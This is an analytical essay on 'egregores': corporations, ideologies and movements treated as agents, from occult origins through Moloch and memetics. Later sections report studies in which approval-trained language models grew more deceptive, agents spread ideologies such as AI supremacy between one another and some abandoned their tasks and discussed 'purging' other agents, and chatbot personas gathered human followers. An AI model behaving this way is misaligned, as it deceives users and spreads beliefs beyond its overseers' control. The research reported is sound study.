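# Egregores: ideologies, corporations and movements treated as agents with goals of their own

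## What "egregore" means and how the word reached rationalist blogs

An egregore is a collective of people, or a pattern running across them, that seems to act like a being in its own right. The word comes from Western occultism, where it usually means a spirit made of a group's thoughts. Writers with little or no interest in spirits now use it for corporations, nations, ideologies and political movements. Many of them belong to the rationalist community or to the circle of former members who call themselves post-rationalists. The rationalist community is a loose network of people who write about clear thinking and the risks of artificial intelligence, and its best-known forum is the website LessWrong.

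Suppose a company requires every team to file a weekly status report. The staff and their managers think the reports are useless, and so, privately, does the director who receives them. Each team files because the other teams do and a gap would look bad, and the director keeps the rule because dropping it might look slack to head office. Ten years later, half the staff have left and the reports still come in every Friday. No person in the building wants them, so it is natural to say that the company does. "Egregore" is a name for whatever seems to want the reports in a case like this, and most of the disagreement about egregores is over whether anything really does.

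### From watchers to group minds

The Greek word *egregoros* means "wakeful". In the Greek translation of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text that most churches left out of the Bible, the *egregoroi* are the watchers, angels who never sleep. *Watching Creation* (Mathiesen, 2008) recounts how two hundred of them come down to earth out of desire for mortal women, and how each of their leaders teaches mankind a particular skill. No group of people creates or sustains these beings. In *Egregor*, Bernstein, an English teacher from Israel who had met the word in an occult paperback around 1985, used dictionaries and biblical concordances to trace the Greek back to a Semitic word, *ir*, the "watcher" who descends from heaven in the Book of Daniel.

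The modern use of the word begins in France with the occultist Alphonse Louis Constant, who wrote under the name Éliphas Lévi. He gave egregores most of a chapter in *The Great Secret*, written in 1868 and published in 1898. He described them as colossal cosmic forces, perhaps the souls of stars, that see us no more than we see microbes and crush us because they do not know that we exist. Lévi then declared that he rejected the mythology of the egregores "definitively and absolutely". He came closest to the present meaning when he remarked that every nation might have a protecting angel, which he thought possible but doubtful. Colavito (2018), in *Review of Egregores*, adds that Lévi confused the watchers with their sons, the giants, so the word's meaning was already unclear when later occultists adopted it.

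The French esoteric writer René Guénon nevertheless held Lévi responsible for the group sense. He said Lévi had justified it with an improbable Latin etymology, from *grex*, "flock", when the word is purely Greek and had only ever meant "watcher". This is hard to reconcile with Lévi's chapter, whose egregores do not come from any flock. But the false etymology is an easy mistake to make. A commenter on *Egregore*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, guessed that the word gained its crowd-related meaning because people heard "gregarious" in it.

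Guénon's second complaint has aged better than his first. In *Travail initiatique collectif et « présence » spirituelle* (1952), he granted that a religious or initiatic body has a collective "psychic entity", which some people "very improperly" called an egregore. But he insisted that the collective is only the combined result of its members and cannot rise above their level. Philosophers still dispute a version of this claim when they argue over whether a company has a will beyond those of its members.

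Accounts differ on when the word's meaning changed from an angel to a group mind. *Enchantment, Emergence, and Egregores* (Experimental Theology, 2025) dates the change to the nineteenth century. So do Townhead and Florence in *The Symbolic World vs Egregores Part 1*, who write that magical groups of that period used the word for an entity they had created as a servant. The dated quotations suggest a later change. In 1892 Helena Blavatsky, the founder of Theosophy, still defined egregores as beings of "astral light", the shadows of planetary spirits. By the mid-twentieth century Guénon was complaining about the group sense, which he treated as already current, and W. E. Butler's 1959 handbook for magicians refers to "the magical Egregore, or group form". These texts best fit a shift between Blavatsky and Guénon, although lodges may have used the group sense before it appeared in print.

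A further change made the word usable outside magic. Townhead and Florence describe how occultists who had deliberately made a spirit for their own group began to see similar beings in the mass movements around them, above all Nazism and Communism. These beings seemed to arise by accident whenever enough people behaved alike. The older idea of deliberate making survived in a 1987 article in the magazine *Gnosis*, where Gaetan Delaforge defined an egregore as "a kind of group mind" that arises when people consciously come together for a common purpose. The Christian esotericist Valentin Tomberg, by contrast, held that egregores are demonic and "possess" the groups that feed them. Most modern uses leave out the demonic element but keep the idea that the members have lost control of what they made.

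Peter Carroll gave the word another meaning. He is a founder of chaos magic, a British movement that treats beliefs as tools to adopt and discard. In *Liber Null & Psychonaut*, he proposed that living things generate a psychic field as they evolve, and that this field acts back on them. He wrote that each species has its own egregore, and that people who perceive the human one usually describe it as God. There is no evidence for such a field. Online uses of the word kept the feedback loop, in which many bodies together produce a pattern that in turn shapes them.

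### The word goes online

Nobody has found the first use of "egregore" in its present secular sense, but some early discussions of the term can be dated. When Bernstein first got an internet connection in 1997, a large online community of people interested in magic was already discussing it. In a 2004 postscript, Bernstein reported with some amusement that the old entity had reappeared under a respectable scientific name, "meme", coined by the biologist Richard Dawkins.

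By August 2012, people were already comparing egregores to corporations. Cyborg Anthro Wiki's *Egregore*, which cites a discussion with @mathpunk on 8 August, defines an egregore as a possibly nonhuman form that influences people, "like a corporation or a religious institution". The page also quotes an online encyclopedia entry of the time, according to which others had compared the egregore's relation to its group with the corporation and the meme. On Languagehat, whose author thought the whole subject nonsense, one reader wrote "Sure sounds like corporations to me!" about Lévi's giants, which step on us because they cannot see us.

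Post-rationalists could use such a word without embarrassment. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) portrays them as former rationalists and effective altruists who felt that a life organised around measurable goals left out beauty, ritual and meaning. By the late 2010s this wider scene was open to Tarot, meditation and invented ceremonies, and some of its members were open to chaos magic. People in it gathered on Twitter and in private group chats. Burton found them more interested in what spiritual practices do for people than in whether the doctrines are true, so a term for a spirit could easily circulate there as a half-serious description of social life.

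The word drew a burst of attention in early 2022. BJ Campbell, a writer with no apparent occult background, had noticed that people on social networks seemed to take their moral rules from the network, and that the rules kept changing although no person, organised group or algorithm was deciding them. He called whatever held that power an "egregore". Jordan Hall, who appeared with him in a video on the subject that March, used the word far more loosely, to include all the ancient gods. Townhead and Florence record both uses, writing for a Christian site. Its leading voice, Jonathan Pageau, dismissed the whole idea as an attempt to derive higher beings from human behaviour alone.

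The same peak appears on LessWrong, where ten of the sixteen posts listed under the *Egregores* tag after its May 2026 edit date from 2022 and 2023. The oldest is from August 2017, but users add these tags retrospectively, so its date isn't evidence that its author knew the word.

At least one route from magic to LessWrong is visible in a comment on a short post called *AGI Alignment, or How Do We Stop Our Algorithms From Getting Possessed by Demons?* The commenter recommended the chaos magicians' notion of egregores, "particularly the less woo bits". In the commenter's version, parts of a human mind can copy themselves into other people through communication, and the copies then cooperate across their hosts to form larger and slower minds. Gods, nations and corporations would all be examples. The commenter called them "basically unaligned AIs running on human wetware", meaning systems that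 run on brains and do not share their hosts' interests. The commenter had once been an occultist who believed in spirits literally, and said that this made the idea easy to see, though it may also have made the commenter too ready to see egregores.

LessWrong's edit history shows that the editor who wrote its entry on egregores was sure of having read a definition of the rationalist version somewhere but could not find it again. Someone suggested the deleted blog of a writer called Sister Y, which the editor did not recognise. The editor then posted a description from "imperfect recollection", warning that it might be "way off base", or that people had perhaps never used the word consistently. This first version described an egregore as a collective entity that appears to behave as a single being, with or without legal recognition, and gave America and Microsoft as examples. It left open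 how far such entities can be called minds. A later edit added that egregores often act against the interests of individuals, including their own members, much as predators or parasites do.

The text was still roughly the same in October 2023, when the user gilch made the last change recorded in Alignment Forum's *Egregores*, a copy of the entry on a sister site. Somebody had asked in the discussion whether Moloch would qualify. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that pushes everyone into an outcome nobody wants. By May 2026 the LessWrong entry had a new paragraph that included it. Under the new wording, egregores need no well-defined members and are, in general, programs with "some level of self-persistence" that run on groups of people as hardware. Moloch counts as the egregore of all failures of coordination. This stretched the definition a good deal, because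 a failure of coordination has no equivalent of Microsoft's employees.

### Planning and being selected

The talk of programs and parasites draws on Dawkins's concept of the meme, a unit of culture, such as an idea, a tune or a slogan, that spreads by being copied from mind to mind. A memeplex is a cluster of memes that spread together and support one another, as the doctrines, rituals and duties of a religion do. Some memes become common and others rare through selection, the process by which variants that copy or survive better become common, without foresight.

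*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the philosopher Christian List's account of agency. On this account, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

If a copying error produces a variant of a cold virus that makes its hosts cough a little more, that variant infects more people, and after some months it causes most colds. A doctor may say that the virus "wants" to spread, and this works as shorthand, but no virus particle has any picture of where the healthy people are. A health official who wants a vaccine to reach those same people has a target and a map of cases, and if someone gives her a better map, she will send the vans elsewhere that afternoon. When conditions change for the virus, it keeps doing what used to work until a variant that happens to suit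 the new conditions has left more copies. The virus "wants" to spread only in the sense that it was selected for spreading, and it doesn't plan as the official does.

A slogan can spread because an advertising agency planned its campaign or because people happened to remember that version. Often both are true, and the results look alike from the outside. So if a movement keeps growing, or a company keeps a policy its staff dislike, that doesn't settle whether anything beyond the individual people has a goal.

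Persistence alone is even weaker evidence that something is an agent. In *What Are Egregores?*, a recorded conversation with Hall and Pageau, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke gave the example of a tornado, which keeps itself going but doesn't seek out the conditions it needs, so it will move onto ground that destroys it at once. A tornado would still meet LessWrong's criterion of "some level of self-persistence". Vervaeke thought the social groupings people call egregores had too little top-down control to count as thinking.

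The things called egregores differ greatly by List's standard. A chartered company has a membership list, a board that receives reports on its situation, targets, and a procedure for acting on them, so it is at least a serious candidate for an agent. An ideology has no membership list or board. It exists as imperfect copies in many people's heads, and selection certainly acts on those copies, but whether they together form something that represents the world is an open question. An audience that ends up standing because the front row stood has no organisation or shared creed; each person makes a sensible choice that worsens someone else's view. In all three cases, the result can come about without the members having chosen it, and the shared name draws attention to this. But the name also makes it easy to apply a conclusion that holds for the company to the audience, where nothing supports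 it.

Writers who use the word make three different claims with it, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Talk of egregores is a useful personification of incentives, as with Moloch, and implies no being that does the wanting.
2. Ideologies are real agents that run on human minds, living and competing things that the LessWrong author Valentine calls hypercreatures.
3. Corporations are already misaligned superintelligences, minds that far outperform the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks and pursue goals that differ from those of the people they affect.

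## Egregores as a name for outcomes nobody chose

The most cautious way to talk about egregores is to treat them as figures of speech. On this view, the company's weekly status reports come from people responding sensibly to what the others do, and no separate being wants them. It still helps to have a name for the pattern, and the best-known one is Moloch.

### Moloch and the lake

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a false god whose worshippers sacrifice children. *"Moloch's bargain"?* (Liberman, 2025) traces the present use of the name to Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1955). The poem's second part repeats the name 39 times and describes a monster made of machinery, money, prisons and armies. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) reads the monster as an answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it.

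Alexander introduces the question with a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, a joke scripture. A man complains to the goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want to do. He replies that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she tells him that they should stop, then.

The essay explains why they can't. When people compete for something, such as profit, they sometimes get a chance to gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who take it pull ahead, and those who refuse lose customers or land until few of them are left. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an edge, and what they gave up doesn't come back. Alexander gives fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and couples who both take jobs to outbid other couples for houses near good schools.

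The numerical example comes from an older piece, *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and in clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, none of them makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install one, and each earns $700.

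An owner named Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and start copying him. By the time 400 farms have disconnected their filters, Steve is earning less than he did when everyone filtered.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit of a farm without one | Monthly profit of a farm with one |
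|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

An owner who disconnects his filter gains $299, however many others have already done so, and the other 999 farms together lose $999. Steve can't repair the damage alone, since reconnecting his own filter would cost him $299. He persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact. Mike now earns $999, and the pact starts to break down.

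In his FAQ, Alexander rejects the usual libertarian answer of dividing the lake into private plots, because waste drifts across the boundaries. His own solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't use a filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough, since it would leave an owner a dollar worse off for disconnecting a filter.

Nothing on the lake wants dirty water. Alexander says that nobody literally believes in the demon, and that the personification is powerful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system *isn't* an agent". An agent that wanted a dirty lake would look for another way to pollute it if filters became cheap. But if a filter cost 50 cents a month, less than the dollar of damage it prevents on its owner's farm, every owner would run one and the lake would stay clean.

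Alexander drops this restraint late in the essay, where he writes that the current rulers of the universe, Moloch among them, "want us dead", and hopes that a superintelligence with human values will kill Moloch. This is rhetoric, and his earlier remark applies here too, but a reader who has forgotten it will see Moloch as a villain. It is not surprising that Moloch later appeared in LessWrong's definition of an egregore.

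The name also covers two kinds of trap that need different remedies. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the rules, yet they last. A citizen who became certain that all the others would stop tomorrow could safely stop too. On the lake, the owners met and agreed to filter, but the agreement failed because Steve gains by disconnecting even when he is certain that all the others will go on filtering. The status reports are more like the country than the lake, and might end after one meeting at which all the teams agreed to stop.

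### Ra, a habit of mind

Constantin (2016), in *Ra*, added a second figure to what she called the grimoire. She distinguished it from the first, which stands for coordination problems, where people follow their own interests and together produce a bad result. Ra, named after the Egyptian sun god, is a habit of mind that makes people prefer confusion for its own sake. She summarised it as "the drive to idealize vagueness and despise clarity", and found it above all in people's awe of prestigious institutions whose actual work they couldn't describe. She labelled the essay very speculative and called it mythmaking.

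Constantin's examples are more precise than the definition. The head of a hedge fund, arguing with a friend of hers, finished by saying that 200 PhDs worked for him, so he knew what he was talking about. He expected the number to settle the argument, without claiming that the PhDs agreed with him. Constantin also noticed the habit in herself. She once put off making even a rough estimate of how many lives would be saved if all men got the HPV vaccine, because this was epidemiology and she felt unworthy to attempt it as a non-academic.

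According to Constantin, Ra defends itself with vagueness and confusion, and then with anger, though in her examples it is always a person who does this. Someone pressed for a clear position becomes evasive and shifts between viewpoints, then turns angry and nihilistic if the questioner persists. Constantin thinks this happens because respectable opinion is often incoherent. Anyone who reasons consistently will eventually reach a conclusion that isn't respectable, so consistency itself comes to feel suspect.

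This is the weakest part of the idea because it is hard to test. People also become vague when they don't know the answer and angry when someone presses them, and a believer in Ra can count either reaction as a sign of Ra. Constantin herself warned that poetic definitions of egregores are usually too broad, and several of her readers thought hers was. One suspected that she had grouped multiple real phenomena under one term. Another thought the closest match to her description was the halo effect, the tendency to let one impressive quality influence one's judgement of everything else.

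Constantin considers Ra easy to overcome, because she thinks it dissolves once people say plainly what they want and why they believe what they do. If she is right, recognising Ra is most of what it takes to overcome it. Recognising Moloch helps much less, because even if the owners on the lake understand their situation perfectly, each would still gain $299 by disconnecting their filter.

### Training language models to win an audience

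The lake is a thought experiment, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the same kind of sacrifice in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote competing drafts, and an audience of twenty people, all simulated by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the draft that the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, each trained model competed against its original version on new items, while a separate model checked the texts for deception and other harms.

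The trained models mostly beat the originals, by modest margins. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat the original Llama's in about 56% of comparisons, and the trained Qwen's social media posts won in up to 57.5%, though its pitches barely improved. Harms also rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Disinformation appeared in 1.66% of the original Qwen's posts and 4.79% of those from the version trained on comments. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the source article gave at least 78.

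The summary figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation for social media, which is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%. For sales, they pair a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, which is less than the measurement varied from run to run. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographic profile instead of biography, populist rhetoric and misleading pitches still increased, but election disinformation was unchanged on average.

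Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience. It is less clear whether the deception would work on real customers, who know things that aren't in the description and can punish a seller for making things up.

The experiment does show that selecting for approval can erode honesty even when nobody asks for dishonesty. The audience picked the drafts it liked, and training made similar drafts more common. But each model was learning from contests between its own drafts, so no honest seller lost its market and no rival had to lower its standards to keep up. El and Zou therefore found the incentive that starts a Moloch trap, but did not test the competitive pressure that makes everyone else follow. Selection is enough to explain the results, so they give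 no reason to think that a market is an agent.

### Competition that produces cooperation

*Meditations on Moloch* leaves the impression that competition eventually destroys everything people care about. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic, and that niceness has a chance if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That wouldn't be enough on the lake. An owner who counted every dollar his neighbours lost as five cents of his own would still disconnect his filter, because he would gain $299 and count their losses as only about $50. He would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents before he kept the filter on. But real neighbours can also shun a polluter, and Alexander himself lists friendships, traditions and religions among the things that keep people out of traps.

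A more ambitious reply starts from the origin of human values. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge asked what would happen to those values in a world of many competing AI systems. His first evidence was that plankton compete ferociously in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, the others come under pressure to evolve counters to it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads.

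Humans evolved under harsh competition too, and it gave them affection and friendship as well as aggression. Millidge argues that this happened because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, since a group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another. Anger at cheats helps keep such a group stable, and ideas such as duty and justice spread cooperation through a whole society. He therefore thinks competing AIs might develop something recognisably similar.

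Millidge's argument requires that the competitors have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and remember enough of their past dealings for reputations to matter. They must also be unable to calculate what to do afresh in every case. The rule "Thou shalt not steal" is useful to a creature that can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit it, but an AI that could work this out might not need the rule. Millidge concedes that AIs may fail to meet several of these conditions.

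The lake meets most of them, but cooperation still fails. The owners are equals who see each other every month, and all know who disconnected first. But an owner who retaliates by switching off his own filter costs Steve and hundreds of innocent neighbours $1 each, and gains $299 himself. Reputation helps only if people can punish the cheat without harming everyone else, for example by refusing to trade with him.

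Readers of the talk also objected that machines might cooperate well with one another and leave humans out. One commenter added that cooperation which lasts only while it is useful isn't friendship, and that no natural force reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed that competition *can* produce goodness and that it did in human evolution. This is enough to show that Moloch describes one possible result of competition, not a law about it.

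### Whether the figure of speech helps

The case for personifying rests mostly on testimony. *But actually, egregores*, a personal essay, describes a writer who could explain how social media platforms become addictive but didn't change any habits until they pictured the process as a monster, "something that might Get Me". The same picture made it easier to deal with a health insurer, since the writer could forgive the staff and stay on guard against the system. A reader who commented on Alexander's essay said that naming the dynamics "Moloch" had fundamentally changed their view of the world. These reports are believable, but they come from people who already liked the idea, and they can't show whether an equally vivid account of the incentives would have worked as well without the monster.

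Both accounts also show that the figure of the egregore can hide individual responsibility. The reader concluded that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". The essay calls it misplaced to blame TikTok's executives, who are part of a broader system of incentives. It does admit that egregores are an easily abused case of agent detection, the human readiness to see a mind behind events. Steve didn't design the trap on the lake, but he chose to take $299 at a cost of $999 to his neighbours. The executives have less excuse, because they can change what their platform recommends to all its users, even if a rival gains by it, whereas Steve can't clean the lake by himself.

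Some people can also change the incentives for everyone else. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. Competitive pressure exists in all three areas, but somebody at OpenAI had set a policy restricting election material.

The lake's closest real counterpart is the cod fishery off eastern Canada. Fishermen heard warnings that it would collapse, but none wanted to leave fish for competitors to catch. The fishery collapsed and put them out of business. "Moloch" describes the fishermen's position well but the government's poorly, because, as Alexander's FAQ points out, Canada could have imposed strict quotas if people hadn't resisted regulation.

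## Ideologies as agents that run on human minds

In 2022 the LessWrong author Valentine argued that Communism, Nazism, QAnon and the flat-Earth movement are living things that compete for human minds and use them to think. He means these hypercreatures far more literally than Alexander means Moloch. A fish-farm owner who disconnects his filter knows what he is doing and why it is profitable, but Valentine thinks that people in the grip of an ideology often don't know what they are doing or why.

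### Valentine's argument

Valentine wrote informally and left many details to his readers, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Ideologies compete for land, money, political power and, most of all, human minds. The internet has sped up the contest.
2. Selection favours the ideologies that capture people best, so the survivors are very good at it.
3. Intelligence doesn't depend on what it runs on. If a computer program could be a superintelligent agent, so could a pattern spread across millions of brains.
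4. By that standard several superintelligent agents already exist, and most of them pursue ends that are bad for people.
5. Work on aligning computers, which means getting AI systems to pursue human goals, therefore starts in the wrong place. "We're already in AI takeoff", Valentine wrote, with the AI running on human minds.

Valentine calls the method of capture "stupefaction", a kind of numbness, unrelated to IQ, in which people lose touch with physical facts and fall back on what they are supposed to say. People in this state are easy to program. Thinking clearly about the dangers of AI requires the opposite state, so Valentine believes hypercreatures benefit when people can't reach it.

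Valentine expected readers to accuse him of mysticism, and denied that he was positing a "ghost in the machine", any more than he does when he calls a person an intelligent agent. This is a fair reply, because a person can want lunch even though no single brain cell does. An ideology could likewise be an agent without a separate spirit. But a person can picture the kitchen and walk to it because of how their brain cells work together. Valentine needs evidence that believers are organised in a comparable way, and the claim that intelligence can run on anything isn't evidence of that.

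His most concrete example is the tax return that Americans have to file every year, although the technology exists to make filing easy. Lobbying explains how the system survives, but Valentine asks what intelligence is behind the lobbying. The lobbying doesn't depend on the obvious person to blame, the head of the company that sells TurboTax, a tax-filing program. A chief executive who stopped pursuing profit for the company would lose the job, and the lobbying would continue under someone else.

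All the apparent planning in this story happens inside a company, where particular people hire lobbyists and a board can replace the chief executive. The example may support treating companies as agents, but it gives little reason to treat the flat-Earth movement as one, because the movement has no board.

### What memetics can support

The idea that beliefs compete and adapt comes from memetics, the field that grew out of Dawkins's concept of the meme. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that memes can spread whether or not they are true or good for their carriers. He later compared religions to computer viruses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that memes had largely built the human mind by restructuring the brain.

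Dennett often compared ideas to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow them both. He suggested that ideas can likewise lead people to act in ways that benefit the idea but go against their own interests. The fluke does this without understanding anything about ants or sheep, so if ideologies work the same way, they can capture people without being intelligent.

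Memetics also has the well-known problem that nobody has found a clear unit. Christianity might be one meme, or each doctrine or line of a hymn might be. Valentine accepts this, and even thinks it ended memetics as an academic field, but he points out that biologists studied living things without first defining life. He places the study of egregores "post Darwin but pre Watson & Crick". But Darwin could count pigeons and compare their beaks, while a memeticist who can't tell where one meme ends and the next begins can't count copies, and so can't easily show that one meme has outcompeted another.

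People also copy ideas unreliably. Selection builds complicated things only if copies are accurate enough to preserve earlier improvements, and one of Valentine's readers argued that ideas mutate too fast for that. If a doctrine has twenty parts, and each survives a retelling 95% of the time, the whole doctrine survives about 36% of the time. A believer would have to convert nearly three people, on average, to leave one intact copy. Valentine answered that the evolution of memes had produced civilisation, the Crusades and the Nazis. The reader agreed that some ideas had enormous effects, but suspected that they became common more by chance than by adaptation.

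Churches have preserved some of their texts for centuries, but scribes and priests did this deliberately, by checking copies and correcting mistakes. People also change doctrines deliberately. Henry VIII kept most Catholic teaching but dropped the pope's authority when the pope wouldn't annul his marriage. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected more generally that people seldom copy ideas. They rebuild them from what they hear, guided by what they already believe and want, and the versions resemble one another partly because human minds are alike.

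### Does an ideology plan?

The argument depends most on whether an ideology plans, like the health official with her map of cases, or has only been shaped by selection, like the cold virus.

Valentine doesn't distinguish between noticing a threat and evolving a defence against it. He writes that a hypercreature will notice when people become immune to it and then "evolve weaponry", and he calls this the intentional part of the process. But a defence can evolve without anything being noticed, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

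The reader who had raised the problem of mutation also asked where the thinking happens. If an ideology thinks separately inside each believer, it has no more brainpower than that believer, but if it thinks through conversations across a whole movement, it must be very slow, since it has to wait for people to talk. Valentine replied that it does both. He said the Black Lives Matter slogan "Silence is violence" caught on because it was evocative and helped the movement against its opponents. He also said the movement exists in its supporters, in opponents who repeat its claims to dispute them, and on web pages and billboards. This explains where copies of the movement's ideas are, but the slogan could have spread this way without the movement as a whole planning anything.

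Two readers disagreed about whether ideologies would defend themselves against an AI built to remove irrational ideologies from people's minds. The first, who had learned much of the theory from Valentine, suggested that they might not resist, because they had never met such a threat and each believer would expect the AI to prove them right. The second thought the plan was hopeless, because an ideology that has captured someone can use that person's whole brain, so any danger the person can foresee will trigger a defence.

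The first reader answered from experience that working through an emotional wound in therapy or meditation can leave someone calmer about politics, because it removes the need that the ideology relied on. Nothing then steers that person away from doing it again. Valentine doubted that a purely technical approach to AI could work, but agreed that if it did, it would hit the hypercreatures in "an evolutionary blindspot". A planner that could use millions of brains should have few such blindspots.

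He also conceded that harmful hypercreatures have "very little foresight" and will be as shocked as everyone else when human-level AI arrives. He explained that they have to plan with stupefied minds, which can't think about a real future. That explanation may be right, but a superintelligence would not miss a danger that many humans have written books about.

Believers make plans that benefit their ideology. A missionary chooses which town to visit, and a party's strategist decides what to leave out of a speech. But these plans belong to a person, or perhaps to an organisation. If a movement prepared for a new danger that none of its members or organisations had foreseen, that would be evidence that the ideology itself plans, but Valentine gives no such example.

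Another reader suggested that Communism, QAnon and similar movements are better understood as alliances. Nobody achieves much alone, so people rely on others to gather information, do specialised work and lead them, which requires trust. On this view, members use the movement for their own ends. Valentine's own rough definition of a hypercreature, an attempted solution to a coordination problem, is similar. The alliance account explains why people join and stay loyal without assuming that the movement is itself an agent.

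### Whether to fight egregores

Scott Alexander objected to the practical conclusion. He said the people who had contributed most to AI alignment, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had mostly worked on concrete questions. He thought they understood their own biases well, but had learned to do so through good scientific work and conversation with other curious people. As far as he knew, none of them had deliberately fought egregores.

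Valentine replied that he would expect this, because stupefaction cuts people off from concrete reality. He added that LessWrong existed largely because Yudkowsky had noticed his own stupidity and worked hard to correct it. Alexander still didn't see why fighting egregores wouldn't be one more distraction. Valentine's reply makes his theory hard to test, because he can attribute good work to freedom from hypercreatures and bad work to capture by them.

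The discussion of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, was more useful. A reader observed that they follow the news closely yet seem to keep their judgement. Valentine explained that forecasters find out whether they were right, as a basketball player sees whether the ball goes in, while astrologers don't. This is good advice for staying sane, but it works equally well against ordinary mistakes.

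Other readers pointed out that getting rid of every harmful ideology would still leave the technical problem of making an AI pursue any chosen goal. Commercial pressure might leave little time to solve it.

The remedy drew the harshest criticism. One reader said that movements that start by trying to free themselves from society's bad memes have a success rate of zero, and that their members almost always end up with worse ones. The figure is rhetorical, since the reader had not counted. Valentine's example of a good hypercreature is the birth of science, but as this reader noted, the early scientists developed better habits of thought because they wanted to know how objects fall, not because they had set out to purify their minds.

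### Ideas that spread between language models

Researchers can give a belief to a group of language models, read every message they send, and repeat the experiment with a different belief, which is impossible with a historical movement such as the Reformation. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues did this in *Mind Viruses* (2026) with AI agents, which are models that can message one another and use tools such as a computer's file system. In one set-up, six agents shared a programming project. One of them started with a belief and instructions to spread it, and could only send messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AIs to the supremacy of one country or of AIs over humans. Afterwards, another model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

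The harmless beliefs spread more easily. Concern for AI welfare took hold in almost every model tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their work and discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and the beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent.

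The other set-up was a chain, in which an infected agent met a fresh one, and the newly infected agent met another fresh one in the next round. Agents kept their files between rounds but not their memory of conversations. Messages that asked for a particular action, such as saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, passed from the first agent to its partner 61% of the time, and later carriers passed them on in about half of their attempts.

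Ideologies often changed as they spread, because the agents retold each message in their own words, toned it down and mixed it with their existing instructions. A message about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer system the agents ran on, and one about AI rights became a general promise to treat the next mind as real. The altered messages spread as well as before. Some ideologies survived ten rounds mostly intact, but only after the experimenters had selected for messages that kept their content.

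This is what we would expect if Sperber's objection is right, and it counts against the idea that the message had a goal. An agent that wanted American dominance would have tried to correct the drift. The agents kept repeating whatever they found acceptable, so the original aim disappeared while the habit of passing something on survived.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its own files. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused outright, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in the chain as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the team found several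 attempts at such messages but no sign that any had spread very successfully.

Selection in these experiments was not entirely blind, because Kimi K2.5, the model that rewrote the messages between trials, had the goal of making a belief spread, and each infected agent could work out how to approach the next. But there was no sign that the group as a whole was also planning.

The messages also shared an odd style, full of talk about consciousness and resonance, whatever belief they carried. This style came largely from Kimi K2.5's own associations rather than from selection, since messages the model had just written contained most of these themes about as often as messages that had survived. Inside Qwen, the activity that went with the style resembled the activity for several mystical characters, including "egregore".

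### Chatbot personas with followers

A similar style had already appeared in public. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who believed they had awakened a persona in their chatbot, usually ChatGPT 4o. From about April 2025, these users posted manifestos on the persona's behalf, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas elsewhere. They repeatedly mentioned spirals, and Lopez calls the loose creed behind their writings Spiralism.

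This evidence is suggestive but limited. Lopez read public posts by hand, found few full transcripts and had no comparison group. The posts also leave out people who talked to the same chatbot without posting about it. Several of the known conversations began with a prompt the user had found online, so it is often unclear whether the persona or the user took the initiative. Lopez thinks the models most likely arrived at a self-perpetuating memeplex by accident.

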